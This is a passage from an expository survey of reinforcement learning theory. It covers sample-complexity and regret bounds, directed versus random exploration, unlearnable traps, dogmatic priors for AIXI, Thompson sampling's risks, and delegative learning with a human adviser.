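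Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that no algorithm can avoid this choice. If a learner pulls the worse-looking lever only finitely often, there is another problem in which that lever is better but, by bad luck, gives the same few results. In that problem the learner has a positive chance of settling on the wrong lever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The conflict concerns regret averaged over all runs, including the unlucky ones. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter standard that, with probability 1 − δ, limits the number of mistakes for every ε at once. An algorithm that meets it converges to the optimal policy with that probability and has low regret in those runs. An ordinary bound for a single ε guarantees much less, since a learner can satisfy it while falling short of optimal by ε/2 forever.

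Both measures count what the agent loses while learning. Sometimes the agent has a practice period in which losses don't matter, and the only aim is to end up with a good policy. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) describes problems of this kind in which low-regret algorithms need exponentially more data than an algorithm designed for that aim. A learner that must keep its regret low cannot run many experiments that yield little reward, however informative they are.

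### The best known bounds for finite Markov decision processes

For a Markov decision process with S states and A actions in each state, theorists have nearly settled how many mistakes are unavoidable. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor. For any algorithm, some environment of this size forces a number of mistakes of the order of

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(1/δ)

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proved this lower bound for all policies. It also gave an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors if each action has at most two possible next states. Ma and Lee's algorithm, EUBRL, matches the bound without that restriction when ε is at most 1/(S(1 − γ)), although they define the count differently.

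*Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2018) lists several earlier guarantees, which were far weaker. The table applies them to an environment with 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Leading terms | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning (2006) | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 80 trillion |
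| R-max (2002) | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 1.6 trillion |
| MoRMax (2010) | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 8 billion |
| EUBRL (2025) | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A / (ε(1 − γ)²) | 9.6 million |
| Lower bound | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | 8 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and part of the improvement comes from sharper proofs, so the table doesn't show that one algorithm learns a million times faster than another in practice.

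A full description of how each action moves the agent between states takes about S²A numbers, but the lower bound grows only with SA. This difference led Kakade to suggest that an agent can act almost optimally without an accurate model of its environment.

Most of the 8 million steps are due to randomness in the results of actions. If an action always had the same result in a given state, the agent could learn that result by trying the action there once. For such deterministic environments, Kakade proves matching upper and lower bounds on the order of S × A × T, where T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With T = 10, that is 800 steps.

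Regret is usually studied over K episodes of H steps, with the agent starting again after each episode. When the rules may differ from step to step within an episode, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least the order of √(H³SAK), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this formula gives about 280,000 points, or 0.28 per episode out of a possible 10.

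Until 2026 the best algorithms exceeded this bound by factors that grow with the logarithm of K, because they explored too much. UCBVI, for example, adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, and the bonus is larger for actions it has tried less. These bonuses are larger than necessary because they are set to make it very unlikely that any estimate is too low in any of the K episodes. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) let the logarithm in the bonus shrink as trials accumulate. Some estimates are then too low, but Zamir and colleagues prove that the total harm is small. Their algorithm is the first to match the lower bound up to a constant factor. For a million episodes, this removes a factor of about 14 from UCBVI's bound. The result holds only when K is large enough, and the bonus contains constants of 64 and 4,096, which Zamir and colleagues think could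 be much smaller.

A simpler method samples one environment from the agent's current beliefs before each episode and acts optimally for it. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for any prior and large K, the method's regret averaged over that prior is at most of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors. An agent can therefore come close to the best rate achievable for the hardest prior without planning its experiments.

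Many environments are easier than the worst case. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) is among the papers whose regret bounds shrink when outcomes are nearly deterministic or when the best action is clearly better than the rest. In the second case, regret can grow with the logarithm of K instead of its square root.

### Random and directed exploration

All of these algorithms direct their exploration towards what they have not yet learned. The simplest alternative is to act at random some of the time. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this fails badly.

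A diver starts at the top left of a grid with n rows and n columns, and sinks one row per step while moving left or right. Only a diver who goes right every time reaches the chest in the bottom right corner. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, which adds 1 point, or a bomb, which subtracts 1 point. Each move right along this path subtracts 0.01/n points. The diver has two buttons and must find out in each cell which one moves right.

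A diver who presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability 1/2ⁿ per episode. For n = 50 the average wait is about 1.1 quadrillion episodes. The fastest possible method is to move right in cells where the correct button is known and guess in the others. A wrong guess ends the attempt but reveals the correct button, so the diver gets at least one cell further in every episode.

| Way of exploring | Episodes needed for n = 50 |
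|---|---|
| Fastest possible | 25.5 on average |
| Assume treasure until the chest proves otherwise | at most 50 |
| Draw "treasure" or "bomb" from current beliefs before each episode | about 100 at most, on average |
| Best current guess, with random deviations | of the order of 2⁵⁰ |
| Best current guess only | may never learn |
| Explore only for information available at the next step | may never learn |

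The last method fails because the diver has nothing more to learn in an intermediate cell once it knows what the buttons there do. The cell is still useful because it leads to one where the diver can learn more, and Osband and colleagues call methods that take this into account "deep exploration". The random diver resembles the forgetful learner of the ten-bit code. It may know most of the route, but it does not use that knowledge to reach the part it has not seen.

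Oh and Iyengar measured the difference on a chain of states with a reward of 1 at the far end and 0.001 at the near end, where each move went the wrong way with probability 0.2. They ran each learner for 10,000 steps and averaged its score over 300 runs. On a chain of 10 states, a learner that sometimes acted at random collected 2,435 points, and their best directed learner collected 7,090. On a chain of 50 states, the scores were 3 and 5,581.

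Kakade's analysis of R-max explains why optimism avoids the exponential wait. R-max treats an action in a given state as unknown until it has tried it there m times, and it follows the plan that would be best if every state with unknown actions gave the maximum reward forever. If this plan is unlikely to reach such a state soon, its predicted value is nearly correct, and since the prediction was optimistic, the plan must be nearly optimal. Otherwise the plan has a fair chance of reaching such a state and adding to the count of trials there. R-max can make at most m × S × A of these trials before no unknown actions are left, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

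However, an optimistic learner differs from the Bayes-optimal agent in more than speed. It would go for the chest even if the odds of treasure were one in a million, or if only one episode remained. The Bayes-optimal agent would weigh the reward it would lose by looking against the probability of finding treasure and the time left to collect it.

### An algorithm for arbitrary environments

The bounds so far rely on states that the agent can revisit. In a general environment, the next observation may depend on the whole history, and no history occurs twice, so the agent cannot count how often an action led to a given result. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) solves this with an algorithm called MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning). MERL starts from a list of N candidate environments, which must include the true one,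 and compares them by the rewards they predict.

At each decision, MERL searches the policies that are optimal for the environments still on its list. It finds the policy and the pair of those environments for which expected reward over the next d steps differs most. The horizon d is large enough that later rewards are negligible after discounting, and is about 67 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

If the largest disagreement exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps and compares the reward it receives with the two predictions. Suppose one environment predicts 6 points and the other 4. The true environment is still on the list, so its prediction must be between 4 and 6, and at least one of the two must be wrong by a point or more. A single result could be due to chance, so MERL adds up each environment's errors over many such experiments and removes an environment once its total is larger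 than chance would plausibly explain. The true environment's errors average zero, so with high probability it stays.

If the disagreement is ε/4 or less, MERL acts optimally for the first environment on the list. That environment need not be the true one, because every policy MERL might choose has nearly the same value in all the remaining candidates. An agent can thus become almost optimal while still uncertain about the world.

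Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) × log²(N / (δε(1 − γ)))

With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the leading term is 1,000/(0.01 × 0.001), or 100 million steps. With the logarithms and large constants included, the full theorem guarantees only that MERL makes fewer than about 10¹⁸ mistakes for δ = 0.05. Most of that total comes from steps on which MERL is acting well but is likely to begin an experiment soon. Kakade's definition counts these steps as mistakes. MERL's computing time can grow exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead, so it is a tool for proving what is possible.

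The method also works for some infinite classes. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between any policy's values in the two, after any history. If finitely many balls of radius ε cover the class, the number of balls replaces N in the bound, and the guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε. Classes that are compact under this distance always have such a cover.

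For non-compact classes there is in general no finite bound, as a variant of the lever problem shows. Lever A always gives half a point. Lever B either never gives anything or starts giving one point per pull at some step k, which can be any number. If an agent stops testing B for good and B starts giving points later, the agent loses half a point per step from then on. An agent that never stops testing B makes infinitely many mistakes if B never gives anything. So every agent makes infinitely many mistakes in at least one environment in the class.

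The class of all computable environments, which AIXI's prior covers, is also non-compact, and no finite bound on how long an agent stays short of optimal holds for every environment in it. Solomonoff's predictor, by contrast, has a finite total error in every computable environment, although the bound on that error rises with the environment's complexity.

### Why acting can cost N where predicting costs log N

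A noise-free predictor needs about 10 informative bits to pick out one of 1,000 equally likely environments, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. MERL's leading term is 10 million times larger. The example Lattimore and colleagues use to prove their lower bound shows where this difference comes from and that it isn't a weakness of MERL.

In one state, the agent chooses among 1,000 actions. Each action has about a 50% chance of leading to a state that gives one point per step, and otherwise leads to a state that gives none. The agent stays in either state for about 10 steps before it can choose again. In environment k, action k has a 51% chance of leading to the rewarding state. A stay there yields about 10 points, so action k yields about 0.1 points more on average than the other actions, which is the chosen ε.

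Telling a 51% chance from a 50% chance takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000 trials. Each trial takes about 10 steps, so testing one action takes about 100,000 steps and testing all 1,000 takes about 100 million. No algorithm can do better than this order of magnitude, because trials of action 7 give no information about whether action 8 or action 9 is the good one.

Noise and waiting account for a factor of 100,000, and having to act accounts for the remaining factor of 100. If the good action always gave a reward and the others never did, an agent would still need 500.5 tries on average to find it. Each failed try rules out only one environment, whereas each useful answer in the ten-bit code ruled out half of the remaining codes.

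The error bound for Bayesian prediction still applies in this example, so a Bayesian mixture over the 1,000 environments predicts the results of the agent's actions with a total squared error of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, however long the agent continues. But if the agent only tries action 7, and that is not the good one, the mixture learns to predict 50%. Those predictions are excellent, yet the agent has learned almost nothing about which of the other 999 actions is good, because it has never observed their results.

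Regret again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates when every action is informative about every candidate. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study the control of physical systems, such as machines whose positions and forces vary continuously. Their algorithm has m candidate models. At regular intervals it picks one at random, favouring those that have predicted well, and follows that model's policy with a little noise added to each action. They assume that under any of these policies, the noise makes each wrong model mispredict by some minimum amount on average. Regret then grows with ln m, so going from a thousand models to a million only doubles that part of the bound. Regret is also inversely proportional to the gap between the models' predictions, so the guarantee becomes weak when two models are hard to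 tell apart. The 1,000-action example violates the assumption, since an agent that mostly tries action 7 gets almost no evidence about the other actions.

In finite Markov decision processes, a bound based on counting environments can greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 80 state-action pairs. If each pair could work in just two ways, there would be 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible environments, and MERL's bound would be proportional to that number. Algorithms designed for these processes test each pair separately, and each test gives evidence about all the environments. The leading term in their bounds is proportional to 80, the base-2 logarithm of the number of environments.

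## When the learner never reaches the optimum

Most of the learners described so far were slow but would have become optimal with more experience. Other learners never become optimal, however long they run, and some of these make no errors in reasoning.

### Two buttons

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, used a puzzle about two buttons in a discussion of her research agenda. One button sends whoever presses it to heaven forever, and the other sends them to hell forever. The only way to find out which is which is to press one, and anyone who hasn't pressed one within a minute also goes to hell. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) formalizes the same problem.

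In the first of two environments, an agent earns a point per step as long as it takes action a, but action b moves it permanently to a state where it earns nothing. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Suppose the agent takes action a first with probability p. It then loses nearly everything with probability 1 − p in the first environment and with probability p in the second. These probabilities sum to 1, so in at least one environment the agent can expect to lose at least half of what the informed agent would collect. An agent that picks its first action by tossing a fair coin can expect to lose half in both environments, and no algorithm has a better worst case.

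If the two environments are equally likely beforehand, an agent that tosses the coin does as well from the first step as the Bayes-optimal agent, which has no better information. Its expected shortfall is therefore due entirely to ignorance rather than inefficiency. Yet in half of its runs it never catches up with the informed agent, because by the time it knows which action was right, it can no longer use that knowledge.

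Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces an agent's regret to grow in proportion to time. Whether the panel contains such a trap depends on what is uncertain. If a fair coin inside the machine decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment. The informed agent knows about the coin but not how it will land, so it also goes to hell half the time, and no agent has any regret relative to it.

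### Which environments an agent can learn

Kosoy's definition of learnability precisely distinguishes slow learning from impossible learning. Regret is the discounted value of the informed agent minus that of the learner, scaled so that earning one point at every step has a value of 1. A class of environments is learnable if there is one method whose regret approaches 0 in every environment of the class as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The method may depend on γ, but it isn't told which environment it is in.

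A higher γ gives more weight to later rewards, so a fixed period of learning matters less. Suppose an informed agent earns a point at every step, while a learning agent earns nothing during 20 steps of exploration and behaves perfectly afterwards. The learning agent loses 18% of the available value if γ is 0.99, 2% if γ is 0.999 and 0.2% if γ is 0.9999. An agent that takes the wrong action in the two-action example loses about 99% or more in all three cases.

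Asymptotic optimality requires only that, as time goes to infinity, the agent performs as well as the best policy from the situation it has reached. An agent permanently trapped where all actions are equally bad meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

No agent can learn a class that contains both versions of the two-action example. The class of all computable environments contains both, because a short program can simulate either one. The previous section gave a different negative result for this class, about the number of steps on which an agent falls short of what is still achievable. Neither problem arises in prediction with the Solomonoff prior.

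A class with only one environment is always learnable, because the learner can follow the optimal policy for that environment. Learnability is therefore a property of a set of possible environments, and a single environment can be called learnable or unlearnable only once the alternatives are specified.

### A perfect Bayesian that never finds out

AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, so its choice in every such dilemma is well defined, but that choice can depend heavily on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any given policy.

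Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as always pulling lever A, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which is a weighted average of all computable environments. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. The new prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so with ε = 0.01 the agent begins about 99% sure that deviating from the policy will end all reward.

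While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so no observation can change their relative weights. After a million steps, the agent is still 99% sure that it is in ν. On a scale where the maximum reward forever has value 1, deviating has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. Obeying has the same value in both environments, so it is the only optimal action unless the agent expects almost no reward from the policy, a value of 0.01 or less.

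This agent is Bayes-optimal because it updates and plans perfectly. Someone who is 99% sure that an action brings permanent ruin, and who can live tolerably without it, is right to avoid it. Bayes-optimality doesn't depend on where the 99% came from. Realizability doesn't prevent this either, because the dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a positive weight. Like the agent in the previous section that only tried action 7, this agent predicts the results of the actions it takes well but learns nothing about the others.

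Leike and Hutter use the construction to show that, for any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from the policy's by less than that margin in every environment. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it exactly. For a predictor, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the error bound, but AIXI has no such guarantee. Saying that a learner will eventually act like AIXI therefore tells us very little unless we specify the prior.

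The dogmatic prior is artificial, because its designer has to build the favoured policy into it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a more natural example, similar to the lever that starts giving reward at an unknown step. A safe action always earns half a point. A risky action earns nothing before some step i and a full point from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never earning points, and divides the rest among all possible values of i, with less for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

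At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets no reward. It is now 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so it never tries again. If the action in fact starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on, and nothing it observes gives it a reason to reconsider.

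### Thompson sampling

Exploration can pay off in the long run, but it can also lead into traps. Leike (2016) writes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that it is generally unclear how to weigh the benefits against the risks. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, uses randomness to make this trade-off. As in the previous section, the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it.

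*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that a Thompson sampling agent's expected shortfall from the best value still available approaches zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Each time it samples an environment, the agent has to follow that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future.

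The proof relies on a property of Bayesian updating. With probability 1, the posterior probability of the true environment does not approach zero, so the agent keeps drawing the true environment and acting optimally for it. This gives it unlimited evidence about what the optimal policy yields. If a false environment predicts something better, the agent eventually draws that one too, acts on the prediction and finds that it is wrong. An agent with the dogmatic prior above would draw something other than the threatening environment about once in 100 draws. It would then usually disobey and find out whether the threat was real.

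Under this guarantee, the probability of a serious mistake approaches zero, but the agent can still make infinitely many such mistakes, like the checking learner in the previous section. For instance, it may keep returning, at ever longer intervals, to a detour that loses reward but might one day lead to more.

Exploration can also lose far more reward than it could ever gain. In one example from the same paper, the first of 1,001 levers gives 0.999 points, one unknown lever among the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever and scores one point less per 1,000 pulls than it would with the best lever. A Thompson sampler that makes a new draw after every pull tries about 500 worthless levers before it finds the best one. The Bayes-optimal agent never reaches the optimum, but it scores far more over any reasonable period.

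The greatest danger is that Thompson sampling acts on beliefs the agent considers improbable. A commenter on Kosoy's research agenda imagined an agent that gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial. On each draw, the agent would have a 5% chance of starting one. If its observations didn't change its beliefs, the chance of war would pass one half after 14 draws. Kosoy replied that a suitable agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, but she only sketched how that might work.

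### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues show, in a theorem that rests on two premises, that the danger comes from the goal of asymptotic optimality rather than from a particular method of reaching it.

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every computable environment, with probability 1, the difference between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero.
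2. The true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Maximal reward may still occur infinitely often, as long as it does not fill most of the future that the agent cares about.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed, computable course of action would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. One such event is the agent's destruction.

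Suppose a robot keeps passing a bare power line, and each touch has a 1% chance of destroying it. Suppose it touches the line seven times and never again. There is a computable environment that matches the true one except that an eighth touch would bring the maximum reward forever. The robot observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In the second environment, the best available value is 1 every time the robot passes the line, but the robot's actual value stays below 1 by some margin because the true environment has no heaven. The robot therefore falls short forever in a computable environment, which contradicts the first premise.

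The same argument applies to any other number of touches, so the robot has to keep touching the line for as long as it exists. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 touches and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Even if the robot considers the eighth touch almost certainly harmful, it still has to check in order to be optimal in every computable environment.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. They apply it to Thompson sampling, although the paper on Thompson sampling left open whether it is optimal in this sense. They also state that the existing asymptotically optimal agents they review try everything, whether or not the true environment has a heaven.

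In the second possible outcome, destruction becomes inaccessible to the agent. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because, they argue, any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself. A person denied everything they could use to harm themselves, even a pen, has lost a great deal of freedom. The researchers concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means. It also seems too strong for a robot whose owner has insulated the power line. The theorem does not establish how long any of this takes.

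Its main lesson is that even asymptotic optimality is fatal, although it only requires an agent to do as well as it still can. Learning theorists had long known that agents designed for low regret, a much stricter standard, fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayesian agent such as AIXI to stop exploring at some point and accept that it might be missing something wonderful, just as one of them did as a child when he wondered whether jumping from a great height would let him fly but never tested it.

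When traps are possible, an inefficient learner may never reach the optimum, rather than just reaching it late. A Bayes-optimal agent may permanently avoid something harmless and valuable. An agent that is certain to correct such errors will also eventually fall into a trap that ends its learning, if the opportunity keeps arising.

### Assuming that mistakes are reversible

Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) lists the usual assumptions. One is that the environment occasionally resets the agent to its starting point, and another is that the agent can reach every state from every other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only by what was still possible after its earlier errors, as asymptotic optimality does.

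The paper on Thompson sampling uses a condition called recoverability, which compares two agents. One follows the optimal policy from the start, and the other follows the worst possible policy for t steps before switching to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects after step t approaches zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, Thompson sampling's average regret per step approaches zero, provided the agent's discounting meets some conditions.

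Recoverability is very demanding if the discount factor is constant, because the agent always looks the same distance ahead and the environment has to permit ever faster recovery. The condition is easier to meet if the agent looks further ahead over time. The paper suggests discounting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t. At step 10,000, 90% of the weight falls on about the next 470 steps, and at step 1,000,000, on about the next 4,600.

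Simplifying assumptions are often harmless. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of noise usually works almost as well with another. But Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming mistakes are reversible is harmful, because an algorithm that relies on this assumption ignores the failures that matter most. As Plaut and colleagues put it, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help (2024)* likewise argues that trial and error in general works only where catastrophe is impossible.

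### Asking for help

Kosoy's own solution is delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either acts itself or lets an adviser act for it, and then observes the adviser's action and what happened. The adviser must be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the adviser would behave in it. There are also finitely many states and actions.

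The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check. It samples a hypothesis and uses it to choose an action. If the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe, because the adviser is sane under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

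In the two-action example, the adviser takes action a under one hypothesis and action b under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates on its first step. It learns which environment it is in from the adviser's action, so it needs only one delegation to solve a problem it could never solve by learning alone.

The agent can also become much better than its adviser. If no action is dangerous, an adviser who acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that always delegated to that adviser would do badly. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of the maximum value, is at most of the order of (1 − γ)^¼, and that the number of delegations grows like 1/(1 − γ)^¼. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises only tenfold.

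The bound contains a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so keeping the same guarantee with twice as many hypotheses requires a horizon about 64 times as long. An ideal predictor would need only one more bit of information.

Mentee, a Bayesian agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, also works in environments without a finite list of states. It leaves all exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee needs a prior over all computable environments, so it is an idealisation like AIXI, and the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes to catch up with the mentor.

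Plaut and colleagues give an explicit rate for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the environment and may never see the same state twice. The agent asks for help when its situation differs too much from those in which the mentor has already advised it. This relies on local generalization, their assumption that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably holds for a 3.1 mm spot.

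Over T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor are at most of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, this formula gives about 32,000 for one dimension, 100,000 for two and 530,000 for ten. With ten dimensions, the agent might therefore ask for help on half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations without fail, which is an unsolved problem.

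All three results replace the impossible demand with an assumption about a helper. The same commenter on Kosoy's agenda doubted that this assumption would hold for a powerful agent. A human adviser may act sanely when left alone, but may not know which actions are safe halfway through an agent's plan to build a nuclear reactor. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She suggested that the adviser keep a diary explaining each step, which the agent would have to continue in the same style. The agent would then not build a reactor without explaining it, because the adviser would never do so.

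An agent without a helper can still be cautious. Cohen and colleagues list methods such as planning for the worst plausible outcome, adding a penalty for risk, and taking only actions that probably allow a return to the current state. But caution can keep an agent from exploring, as the dogmatic prior does in extreme form. Kosoy speaks of "Bayesian paranoia" and gives the example of an agent that never raises its left arm because it thinks doing so might send it to hell. She suspects that rationality includes some optimism. The first scientists to experiment with electricity did not know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

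### Whether people avoid traps by thinking or by luck

Children explore a great deal while their parents keep them out of danger, much as an adviser would. Kosoy points out that this doesn't explain how people first learned about the dangers without an adviser. She tentatively suggests that humanity has been lucky in its environment. A small group can hardly lead the whole species into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history then resembles learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She adds that this is not encouraging when it comes to risks from AI.

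The commenter objected that people avoid traps by thinking. Nobody is born knowing that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, or could discover it alone in a lifetime. Avoiding nuclear war also takes continual thought, and nobody can test theories of deterrence by starting wars.

Kosoy replied that passing knowledge from one generation to the next is also a form of learning, and that she used "learning" to mean only that the environment is unknown at first. She also noted that no small group could have used CFCs to destroy humanity, and that governments acted only after some of the damage was visible. The case therefore provides little evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

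She also pointed out that evolution has generated new gene sequences for billions of years without producing one that destroyed all life. She thought the best explanation was that destroying all life is hard. The commenter answered that most species have gone extinct. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because we could only observe a history in which no such gene had appeared.

They disagreed about the two buttons as well. Kosoy wanted an assumption about the world that would exclude such cases, for instance that agents can explore each new layer of reality safely once they have studied the layers before it. The commenter would exclude neither version of the panel, and thought an agent should have a good prior and do its best with it, without any guarantee of becoming optimal. The commenter expected the real world to violate Kosoy's assumption and would not consider an agent safe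 if its guarantees depended on that assumption. Kosoy thought giving up such guarantees would leave unexplained why intelligence works so well in this particular world. She acknowledged that her assumption might amount to little more than assuming the world is learnable.

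## Prior knowledge and the number of samples needed

A learner that already knows a lot can learn quickly even if it makes poor use of its observations. In the ten-bit code example, the learner that combined all its answers was wrong on 10 steps on average, and the forgetful learner was wrong on 2,046. If the forgetful learner knows eight of the ten bits from the start, only four codes are possible. It then makes three wrong guesses on average, each lasting two questions, and is wrong on only 6 steps. Someone who counted mistakes without knowing about the eight bits would think it was the more efficient learner.

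A comparison of sample efficiency therefore means little until it specifies what each learner knew at the start.

### What one bit of prior knowledge saves

Bayes' rule lets us measure prior knowledge and evidence in the same unit, bits. A hypothesis's odds after an observation are its earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each observation adds or subtracts some number of bits. In general, doubling a small prior weight on the true hypothesis reduces the evidence it needs to reach even odds by about one bit. For example, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024 needs about ten bits, and one with a weight of 1/512 needs about nine.

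The number of observations this saves depends on the problem. In the code example, a bit saves one useful question. When a learner has to distinguish a coin with a 60% chance of heads from a fair one, each toss of the biased coin provides only 0.029 bits on average, so a bit saves about 34 tosses.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of samples far more for an agent that has to act. When one of 1,000 actions always gave a reward and the others never did, finding it took 500.5 tries on average. An agent that knows the rewarding action is among the first 500 needs only 250.5 tries on average, and each further bit of information about which action it is roughly halves that number again.

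In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how much prior knowledge reduces a trained network's log loss. They trained one small Transformer on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins for which every bias was equally likely. They then tested both on coins of the first type. Over 256 tosses, the first network's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The first predictor only has to identify which of two biases the coin has, which adds one bit of loss, while the second has to estimate the bias, which adds about 3.3 bits.

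### No free lunch

The learners in the code example start with more knowledge than they seem to. There are 1,024 possible questions, each answered "odd" or "even", so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ conceivable tables of answers, but the learners consider only the 1,024 tables that some hidden code would produce. A learner that considered all the tables equally likely would learn nothing about a new question from the answers to the others, because "odd" and "even" would each be correct in half of the tables consistent with the answers it had seen.

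David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, generalise this observation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three others and three mistakes in the last. This is because a rule and a list of its hits and misses together determine the history, so each of the eight possible lists matches exactly one history. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

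*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies these theorems to cross-validation, the common practice of holding back some data and choosing the learning method that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well.

None of this shows that all learning methods are equally good in practice. Giving every history the same probability amounts to certainty that the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this as an assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution only as a tool and does not recommend believing in it. He says that anyone defending a method has to argue that the real distribution favours it, not just that the distribution isn't uniform, because all methods also perform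 equally well when averaged over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average needs a justification as much as the first, and that Wolpert has given none.

They accept a weaker statement that needs no distribution. For every method that turns data alone into predictions, there is a problem on which it does badly and another such method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. But many standard methods also take as input a set of hypotheses that the user considers relevant, and theorists can prove that these methods perform well relative to that set. The bounds for MERL and Bayesian mixtures are of this kind.

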